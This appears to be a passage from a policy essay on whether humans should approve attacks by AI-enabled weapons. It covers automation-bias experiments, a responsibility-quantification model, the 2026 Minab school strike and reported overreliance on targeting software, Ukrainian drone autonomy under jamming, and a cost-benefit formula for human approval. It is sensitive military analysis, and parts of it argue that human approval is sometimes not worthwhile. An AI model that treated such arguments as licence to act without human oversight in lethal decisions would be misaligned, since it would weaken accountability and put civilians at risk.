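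Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample. They asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a person. They also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge and experience came closest to relying on it appropriately. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the answers.

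Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The second claim is doubtful for a crew that is under attack and has trained on its particular equipment. The researchers also didn't assign participants different levels of AI knowledge, so the curve can't prove that a short training course would make operators overconfident. It is still a reason to worry about training that teaches operators what a system can do but not how it fails.

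The most important decision here is whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people make that decision with advice from a robot. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, but nobody told them that its advice was random.

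In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those trials fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, close to guessing. In a second experiment with on-screen robots, people also reversed themselves in most cases, and slightly more often with the most humanlike robot.

The participants tended to give way when they were unsure, rather than obeying blindly. Those who changed their minds had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who stood firm. The published figures also imply that participants abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones, if their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot went on to disagree. Following advice when in doubt is sensible if the adviser is competent, but the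 participants had no way to discover that the robot wasn't. The result shows that a formal right to overrule a machine may be of little use to someone who is unsure, though the researchers say they were not trying to reproduce real military targeting, and soldiers might abandon good judgments at a different rate.

People judge better how far to trust a machine when they can see results. In the experiments reviewed in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, participants typically learn after each decision whether they and the machine were right, and they come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. A weapon operator may get such feedback in a simulator, but in war it may take months to find out who was in a building, and an operator who wrongly vetoes an attack may never learn of the mistake.

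### Why airline pilots do better

Airliners would crash much more often if people were hopeless at supervising automation. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a working group of American regulators, airlines and manufacturers, examined observers' records from ordinary flights and found that pilots dealt with a malfunction on about 20 percent of them. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), a NASA memorandum, combined this figure with data from a decade in which airlines made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If 20 percent of those flights had a malfunction and human error contributed to 80 percent of the accidents, pilots handled about 49 million malfunctions and human error contributed to about 310 accidents. That is roughly 157,000 malfunctions handled for each such accident.

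This is a useful correction to the laboratory studies, in which researchers design the tasks so that people fail often enough to measure. But most malfunctions are minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, so it doesn't mean that pilots prevented 49 million crashes.

Pilots have several advantages over a weapon operator. An airliner detects most of its own faults, sounds an alarm and shows the crew a checklist, so pilots seldom have to discover the problem themselves. Malfunctions as a group are common enough to keep pilots in practice, and airlines regularly train them in simulators for the dangerous ones. Two pilots check each other, often with several minutes to think. A weapon that has misidentified a bus as a tank sounds no alarm, because its software has detected no error. An enemy may also work hard to fool a weapon and its operator, a problem pilots don't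 face with equipment faults.

Pilots also do much worse when a fault is unfamiliar and the instruments disagree. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it and never recognised the stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The rare, high-stakes situations in the argument for human control are more like this accident than like the ordinary malfunctions.

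Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security unless designers, trainers and commanders have also worked out what that person can usefully do. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. Pilots must watch the catapult launch closely, but the Navy tells them not to touch the control stick during it, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

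### Measuring what the operator adds

An operator may approve every attack and still have almost no effect on which attacks happen. Douer and Meyer (2018) tried to quantify that effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call it causal responsibility, to distinguish it from a person's assigned duties and from legal or moral blame.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Let *Z* be the final action, such as attacking or holding fire, and let *Y* be everything that the machine has measured, concluded and recommended. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows *Y*, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. The operator's share of the responsibility is

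*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The operator's share is zero when the machine's output completely determines what happens, because nothing remains uncertain, and it is 100 percent when the output provides no information about what happens.

Suppose a machine recommends attacking in half of all cases, and its operator changes a fraction *q* of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Then *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and the operator's share is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

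| Recommendations the operator changes | Operator's share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| None | 0% |

When a machine is usually right, a sensible operator seldom overrules it, and so contributes little to the outcome even if they are diligent and have full authority. Douer and Meyer conclude that people often contribute little even in systems that give them major functions, and that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. They also warn that the operator may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

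The measure is useful for identifying approvals that change nothing, but it does not measure whether the operator helps. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. The measure is also an average over all cases, so it is poorly suited to judging a fail-safe. An operator who correctly stops one attack in 10,000 scores close to zero, even if that attack would have destroyed a school full of children. Defenders of human control can fairly reply that they never expected the operator to matter in the other 9,999 cases. They would still have to show that the operator is likely to catch the right one, and the model can't be used to show this. Douer and Meyer add that the model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of both the person and the machine, and that it does not account for time.

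### Interfaces tuned for agreement

Testing may make operators less likely to object. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic makes this argument in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), using the example of CODE, an American program to let one person direct a group of drones. The operator draws a box for the drones to search, confirms each target they find and approves the attack. These three points of control may be less separate than they look because, as Davidovic points out, militaries test the software and its operators together. If the combination makes too many mistakes, developers may keep changing the screen or the training until operators reliably give the answer the developers consider right.

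Davidovic imagines a program that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. During tests, operators distrust it whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the operators then rightly agree with the program more often. Davidovic doubts that operators using a display adjusted this way still have meaningful control over the program.

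The change is an improvement in every case in her example, because the object is never a real bus. If a real bus later appears, the operator will no longer have the detail that would have justified a veto, and nobody will see the problem in the test results because the tests included no such case. Developers could prevent this by including enough cases in which the machine is wrong and rewarding operators who catch the errors. But if the machine errs once in 10,000 targets, a realistic test of 1,000 targets will probably contain no errors. Unless testers add some deliberately, the quickest way to improve the score will be to make operators agree with the machine more often.

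Davidovic sees no moral reason to require a person to confirm each target if the system works as well or better without one. She worries that pretending humans are in control distracts people from other safeguards, such as not using AI for some tasks.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The strike quickly became the main example in the debate over whether people can check targets fast enough to keep up with AI.

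Official findings about responsibility are still incomplete. American military investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States had carried out the attack, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that it had. The mission said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

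The mistake began with an old record of the school building, which had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. But the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

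Accounts of AI's role differ, and they come from unnamed officials and people close to the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports targeting decisions, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and others familiar with the school bombing blamed the people who compile target lists. These sources thought AI would probably have noticed the changes in satellite pictures that people missed.

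In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. People fed the outdated entry into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

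These accounts are compatible if people created the error and then trusted software to catch it. None describes a program mistaking a school for a base by itself or attacking without human approval. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, the claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

The reviewers appear to have had little time. Officials told Bloomberg that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people had prepared the list over years, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Staffing is better evidence, because US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.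 One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or more than four ordinary working weeks. Torpey reports that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for this work reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such short reviews make mistakes inevitable. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September likewise warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

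More time would not have helped a reviewer who only reread the same record. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information and no comparison of old and new pictures, they would have had little reason to doubt it. The aircrew over Serbia could correct headquarters because the camera in the weapon's nose gave them new evidence. Equivalent evidence was easy to find for Minab. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and a 2018 satellite picture showed painted walls and playground markings. The analyst's remarks were in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

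If some users took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the records were sound, they made the same error of omission as the students who stopped checking their gauges. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it has already caught some. Reviewers can now get warnings they lacked in February, but they may also have more reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe.

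Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI copying existing procedures can make the same error faster. He thinks the biggest risk, whether a person or a machine decides, is that nobody checks the result afterwards. Without that check, reviewers can't learn which of the machine's recommendations they should have doubted.

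## Weighing a rare disaster against the everyday cost of human control

Someone who had compared old and new pictures of the school in Minab could probably have stopped the strike. Checking every target this way would also delay some attacks on real military targets and wrongly block others. Premise 5 is the claim that avoiding the harm in the rare case is worth these everyday delays and errors, so testing it requires some idea of how serious they would be.

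To approve each attack, a human operator needs a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three and that the requirement for human approval is "effectively dead". The war provides the best evidence on the drawbacks of human control, but that evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Carey's.

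### How jamming cuts off the pilot

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into its target. The pilot needs a radio link until impact, and a jammer drowns it out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and delays of two to three seconds make moving targets hard to hit.

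*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one of the few detailed tallies of the losses. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months with a Ukrainian drone team and found that 43 percent of its sorties hit the intended target. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About 3 percent failed because of Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about, and at least another 3 percent because of interference from other drones. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent if he also counted missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming.

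Autonomous final guidance lets a drone finish its flight without a link to its pilot. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, marks it on the screen and switches on the lock. An onboard computer then tracks the target through the camera and steers towards it. CSIS found that target-recognition systems could typically lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, well outside the range of a portable jammer. If the link still works, the pilot of one widely used system can make small corrections after lock-on.

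A person therefore still approves each of these attacks and is in the loop by the usual definition, but jamming prevents them from changing the decision afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, roughly as long as the aircrew over Serbia had to recognise the church and steer away.

### What the hit rates show

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organisations agreed on the figures. But the manufacturers want to sell guidance systems, the military wants more of them, and the study includes no sortie records that outsiders could use to check the rates. The study also counts an impact within a reasonable distance as a "hit", even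 if it misses the part of a tank where a strike would destroy it.

Another common figure has a more obvious bias because it comes from a sales pamphlet. The pamphlet, which a New York Times reporter obtained, lists a direct-hit rate of more than 70 percent for the Bumblebee, a drone from a company backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt (DroneXL, 2026).

Jajcay had no commercial interest in the result, and his tally allows a rough check on the CSIS figures. Jamming and interference caused about 37 percent of his team's sorties to fail. Of the remaining 63 percent, about two-thirds hit their targets. If drones that didn't need a link had matched that rate on every sortie, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent. That is near the bottom of the CSIS range, but his team started from a much higher rate, so its gain would have been about 1.6-fold, compared with the three-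 or fourfold gain that CSIS reports. This estimate could be too high, because final guidance can't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot finds the target, or too low, because guidance corrects some of the pilots' aiming mistakes.

The technology has spread quickly since then. Fewer than 0.5% of the drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Axe (2026) reports that AI guidance arrived on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model, the American-made Hornet, in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

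Figures from 2026 mostly give the number of hits but not the number of misses. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026), the deputy commander of one Hornet unit said the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week. He has an interest in advertising the unit's success, but he also warned against giving the drone all the credit. His crews had gained experience, improved their tactics and begun working more closely with intelligence units, and the Hornet was cheap enough to launch in large numbers.

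Jamming is also only one way to stop a drone, and software that steers without a pilot does not stop anyone from shooting the drone down. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps estimated that jamming makes up about 10 percent of efforts against drones. Other methods include nets, interceptors and soldiers with shotguns. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites findings by the London defence institute RUSI that, for attacks deep inside Russia, Ukraine needs 100 to 150 drones for ten to get past air defences.

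### Steering costs more than approving

Most of the improvement in Ukraine comes from automating the steering. According to CSIS, when software guides the final approach, crews can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. CSIS also reports that crews learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. Jajcay says the standard pilot course takes about five weeks and graduates still need experience. Extra launches cost money and can get people killed. Watling (2025) found in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone pilots to push them back from the front.

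Approving the target is much less of a burden if a link is available. The Azov officer said that the software aboard his corps' drones could find, recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps' policy is for a person to make the decision, "because we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". He was speaking to an American news outlet and may have wanted to reassure its readers, and he said only that a person "usually" decides. Still, the corps has apparently judged this burden acceptable, even though it could remove the person and is under heavy pressure to destroy more trucks. Okunev watched a Hornet crew work similarly, with the operator confirming a vehicle before the software completed the attack.

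A force that wants a person to be able to intervene until impact can also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Jajcay, who had not flown them himself, reports that the cable snags on obstacles and that a drone with 10 kilometres of it costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Army Technology cites reports that fibre-optic drones miss their targets as much as 80 percent of the time. The force can therefore keep human control under jamming, but its drones may be more expensive and miss more often.

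### Speed, and missiles that won't wait

For many attacks, human approval adds little delay. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions, so ten more seconds to check the target would have added about 1 percent to that time.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general at an air-power institute, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that the side that finds and attacks targets faster can end a war sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. He expects autonomous weapons to strike more accurately and to misidentify fewer targets because software doesn't get tired, hungry or frightened. As a commander enforcing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, he had aircraft drop bombs without explosives on air-defence weapons that Iraq had placed beside protected sites. Greater accuracy would make such attacks possible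 more often. He also thinks large numbers of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft would help deter wars.

These benefits are plausible, but Deptula gives no error rates, and most of the benefits don't require removing human approval. A person can approve an accurate bomb, and people decided to use the inert bombs over Iraq. He also points out that uncrewed aircraft can stay over a target longer than crewed ones, which leaves time to be sure before attacking. Automating the flight therefore gives a human reviewer more time. His argument for speed is much stronger when the enemy's actions limit the time to decide.

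Missile defence is the clearest example. Suppose a ship detects cruise missiles 27 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so they will arrive in 90 seconds. If one operator needs 15 seconds to check each missile, six checks take the full 90 seconds, and an interceptor must launch well before then. More operators could share the work, but only up to a point, and they might all be looking at the same faulty data.

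Navies therefore let people make some decisions beforehand. Carey writes that the commander of a ship with Aegis chooses among sets of rules that give the system different amounts of freedom against different expected threats, and doesn't approve every interception. Deptula likewise cites Israel's Iron Dome, which has a fully automatic mode. The person who switches on such a mode accepts some risk to an airliner in exchange for a better chance of stopping a missile.

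### A break-even test

Whether human approval is worth the burden of review depends on how often the operator stops a wrong attack, how often the operator blocks a sound one, and how much harm a wrong attack or a blocked sound one would do. Let *p* be the share of a machine's recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that the operator blocks. Let *W* be the harm of a wrong attack, *M* the harm of blocking a sound one, and *c* the burden of reviewing one recommendation, all measured in the same units.

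Without approval, the average harm per recommendation is *p*·*W*. With approval, the wrong attacks that the operator misses do harm of *p*·(1 − *h*)·*W*, the sound attacks that the operator blocks add (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M*, and the review adds *c*. Approval does less harm overall if

*p*·(1 − *h*)·*W* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* + *c* < *p*·*W*,

which simplifies to

*p*·*h*·*W* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* + *c*.

Suppose a machine recommends 100,000 attacks, of which 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A human operator catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and blocks 2 percent of the sound ones, and review has no other drawbacks. The operator stops 70 wrong attacks, misses 30 and blocks 1,998 sound ones. Requiring the operator's approval is worthwhile only if a wrong attack does more than 1,998/70, or about 28.5, times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

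| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong attacks stopped | Sound attacks blocked | *W* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 700 | 1,980 | 2.8 × *M* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 1,998 | 28.5 × *M* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | about 2,000 | 286 × *M* |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | about 2,000 | 2,857 × *M* |

As the machine improves, the operator has fewer errors to catch but still blocks about 2,000 sound attacks. The 70 percent figure is also too high for very rare errors, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Operators might block fewer sound attacks too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than in the table.

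A hundred thousand recommendations is a realistic number for a large war. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 recommendations would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten people. Setting *c* to zero is therefore not too misleading if the reviewers already have a link and a picture of the target. The loss from blocking sound attacks is likely to be much greater than the loss of the operators' time.

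With *c* at zero, the break-even ratio depends on *f* divided by *h*, so halving the number of sound attacks blocked helps as much as doubling the number of errors caught. If operators blocked only 0.1 percent of sound attacks, *W* would need to be about 1.4 times *M* at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. A quick second opinion on each veto might achieve some of this reduction in blocked attacks, provided it does not lead operators to stop objecting.

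The same test applies to a rule that a pilot must keep control until impact. The middle of each range in the CSIS study is a hit rate of 75 percent with final guidance and 15 percent without. At those rates, the rule would prevent 80 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have hit, whether sound or wrong. If the pilot catches 70 percent of the remaining wrong attacks and blocks 2 percent of the remaining sound ones, *W* must exceed about 850 times *M* at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Jajcay estimates that a sortie costs about $500. If blocking a sound attack costs only another drone, *W* must exceed about $425,000. If the target is a gun that will kill soldiers before the next drone arrives, *W* must be far higher.

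### The truck and the missile

Suppose a machine recommends attacking a supply truck beside a church, and a wrong attack would kill 30 people inside the church, so *W* is 30 deaths. If the operator blocks a sound attack, the truck escapes. If one soldier dies for every 100 trucks that escape, *M* is 0.01 deaths. *W* is then 3,000 times *M*, and requiring the operator's approval is worthwhile even if only 1 recommendation in 100,000 is wrong. If the truck carries ammunition and its escape would cause ten times as many deaths, the ratio falls to 300, and requiring approval is still worthwhile at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but not at 1 in 100,000.

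Now suppose the machine reports a missile approaching a ship. A wrong attack would destroy an airliner with 290 people aboard, and an unstopped missile would kill 100 sailors. *W* is only 2.9 times *M*, far below the 28.5 times needed to justify human approval. Over 100,000 recommendations with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring approval would save about 20,000 people in airliners but lead to the deaths of almost 200,000 sailors. If the ship's other defences would stop nine in ten of the missiles that the operator wrongly let through, *M* falls to an average of 10 deaths and the ratio rises to 29, just enough to justify approval.

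The error rate can reverse this result. Friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in 2003. That is the share of wrong shots after people had a chance to intervene, so it doesn't show how often the machine was wrong or how many errors crews caught. But if 18 percent of recommendations were wrong, and operators caught 70 percent of them while blocking 2 percent of the correct ones, human approval would be worthwhile even if *W* were only about 0.13 times *M*. The value of *p* may be even higher in a region full of airliners where nobody has yet fired a missile.

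### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows *p* precisely, partly because testing can't establish very low error rates in realistic conditions. Suppose analysts think rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely. Because expected harm is proportional to *p*, they should use the average, about 1 in 2,000. *W* must then exceed about 57 times *M*, which is much closer to the 28.5 times required at the higher error rate than to the 2,857 times required at the lower one. A serious possibility that the machine is bad therefore counts for more than an equal possibility that it is excellent, so uncertainty about *p* strengthens the case for approval.

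The formula also treats each error separately. If catching one error leads engineers to correct a fault that would have caused nine more wrong attacks, the catch prevents ten times as much harm, and the break-even ratio falls from 28.5 to about 2.9. But without the catch, an inquiry after the first wrong attack might have prevented the other nine anyway. Those nine should count as prevented by human approval only if nobody would otherwise have found the fault in time, for example because many weapons with the same software failed at once.

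A few extreme outcomes can make up most of *W*. Suppose that one wrong attack in 1,000 starts a wider war that does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong attack. The average value of *W* is then about 101 times the ordinary value, almost entirely because of a kind of war that may never have happened before. Small changes in a guess about escalation can therefore change the answer. The same applies to *M*, because losing a ship can also start a war. It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A crew can often get another chance to attack a truck the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a church or bring back a crew lost with its ship.

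Operators may not want to stop a wrong attack even when they recognise it. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, notes that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, yet Russian pilots have hit obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A UN inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. A high value of *h* requires operators who are willing to spare civilians and commanders who let them. The formula also leaves out wrong attacks that people start themselves, which a machine might not have carried out.

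Some people would object to putting *W* and *M* on one scale. The laws of war forbid soldiers from deliberately attacking civilians however useful the attack would be, while the formula would permit any trade-off if *M* were large enough. A military can still use the formula to compare the accidental harm from two procedures. But the commander who chooses the numbers is usually responsible for the soldiers at risk from a blocked attack, not the foreign civilians at risk from a wrong one, and so has a reason to set *W* too low.

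### Autonomy where it is most fragile

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that militaries most want autonomy where it is most dangerous. They want it when an enemy has jammed their communications, when events move too fast for people, and when there is more data than people can examine. In those conditions, nobody may be able to stop a weapon that fails, hurried operators tend to accept what the machine recommends, and the software is likely to encounter unfamiliar or deliberately misleading data. The paper concludes that the cases for and against fully autonomous attacks are "built from the same set of facts".

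One of its examples is Maven, whose image-recognition software was initially trained on pictures of American operations in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for tracking refugees, and developers had to add satellite pictures of Ukraine to its training data. A new war creates urgent demand for such software before developers have had time to adapt it to the location.

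In the formula, unfamiliar data strengthens the case for approval by raising *p*. Hurried operators weaken it because they catch fewer errors, and jamming weakens it by blocking more attacks that should go ahead. The paper therefore gives a good reason to distrust error rates measured in calm conditions, but it doesn't establish that approval would be worthwhile in bad ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that need to respond faster would be exempt. The group argues that people understand very little of a situation in less than about three seconds and learn little more after about seven. One of the supporting studies it cites tested car drivers in a laboratory, so the figures may not apply to someone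 identifying an aircraft on a radar screen.

The paper's Patriot example also undermines its own threshold. The paper argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation, and it says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew had far more than the proposed minimum and still fired. The group accepts that, besides time, operators need training, a useful display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

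Waiting five seconds would hardly matter for a drone strike that takes 15 minutes, so the rule would have little downside in most attacks. It would help least when the link is down and nobody can see the target or send a command, which is also when commanders would probably ask for waivers.

Autonomy is also more fragile for some tasks than for others. If a drone loses its link after a pilot has marked a truck, it only has to keep following that truck, although a bus may still get in the way. If it loses the link while searching a town, it has to identify which vehicles are military, and nobody can correct it if it mistakes a bus for one.

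## The objection that rare cases should not set the general rule

The break-even test supported human approval for the truck beside the church but counted against it for the missile approaching the ship. Yet the argument drawn from Pietrucha's church story concludes that, as a general rule, a person should stay in control. Someone can accept that the strike over Serbia needed a person and still ask why that case should determine how a navy sets up a gun that shoots at missiles.

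The need for a person in some engagements does not imply that a person should control all of them. Requiring human control everywhere would clearly do harm in missile defence, so the general rule cannot be justified by claiming that it is harmless. Two other arguments for the rule are harder to dismiss. Nobody may be able to tell beforehand which engagements will need a person, and armed forces may stretch any exemption to cover cases that its authors never intended.

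In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, notes that the chair of the UN expert group called in April 2026 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that lets the form of control vary. But Winter thinks the safest option is always to keep the weapon under a person's direct control. One of his main reasons is bias, since software might learn to treat men of military age as fighters or to judge people partly by skin colour. That is a strong reason to have a person check attacks on people, but it doesn't apply to a gun that shoots at missiles.

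### Average results

Some critics of the general rule say policy should follow average results. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that if autonomous weapons ever prove better than people at finding the right targets, militaries will be obligated to use them.

The article describes two disasters that people caused. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on the radar plane overhead had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring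 more than 20 people. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the mistake.

The embassy bombing killed far fewer people, but it set off a crisis between two nuclear powers. An average error rate leaves out even more than a death count does, because it treats every mistake as equal. Suppose a force makes 100,000 decisions about whether to attack, 1,000 of them near a protected building such as a school, hospital or church. A machine is wrong in 0.1 percent of the ordinary cases and 20 percent of those near protected buildings. People are wrong in 1 percent of the ordinary cases and 5 percent of those near protected buildings. A mistake kills one person in an ordinary case and 30 near a protected building.

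| Who decides | Mistakes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, everywhere | 299 | 6,099 |
| People, everywhere | 1,040 | 2,490 |
| People near protected buildings, the machine elsewhere | 149 | 1,599 |

The machine makes less than a third as many mistakes as human operators do but kills more than twice as many people. A sensible average therefore has to measure harm, as the break-even ratio does. That average already includes the rare disasters, so nobody has to choose between attending to them and following the results. The last row of the table also has a better result than either of the others, which someone who looked only at overall averages would never find.

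The article's proposal allows for this. It calls for proof that a weapon does better than people in similar circumstances, and it treats fixed, well-mapped targets separately from moving ones. For a fixed target, the pilot mostly carries the bomb to the release point, and a Tomahawk missile can do that from more than 1,000 miles away. For moving targets, the author judged image recognition far too unreliable in 2019. One network tested for the article's illustration had trouble with vehicles in odd positions, and a bus on its side is rare on an ordinary road but not on a battlefield. The software has improved greatly since then, but testing each kind of target separately is still a good idea. Separate testing is not a complete answer, because the warehouse in Belgrade was the kind of fixed target that the article considers easy.

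### Which stories people retell

Another objection is that people remember dramatic rescues and forget the harm that slow or mistaken people do, as in the cases of the helicopters and the embassy. Heller comes close to this objection when he complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an ideal soldier.

The church story spread in the way this objection suggests. Pietrucha and the other aircrew who reviewed the tape wanted to know whether the attack had been "a monumental foul-up by our own command and control". If it was, people made the error as well as catching it, and the incident should count against them as well as in their favour. The embassy bombing came the following month, in the same air campaign. Again the attackers' own side had supplied the wrong coordinates, but this time nobody caught the mistake.

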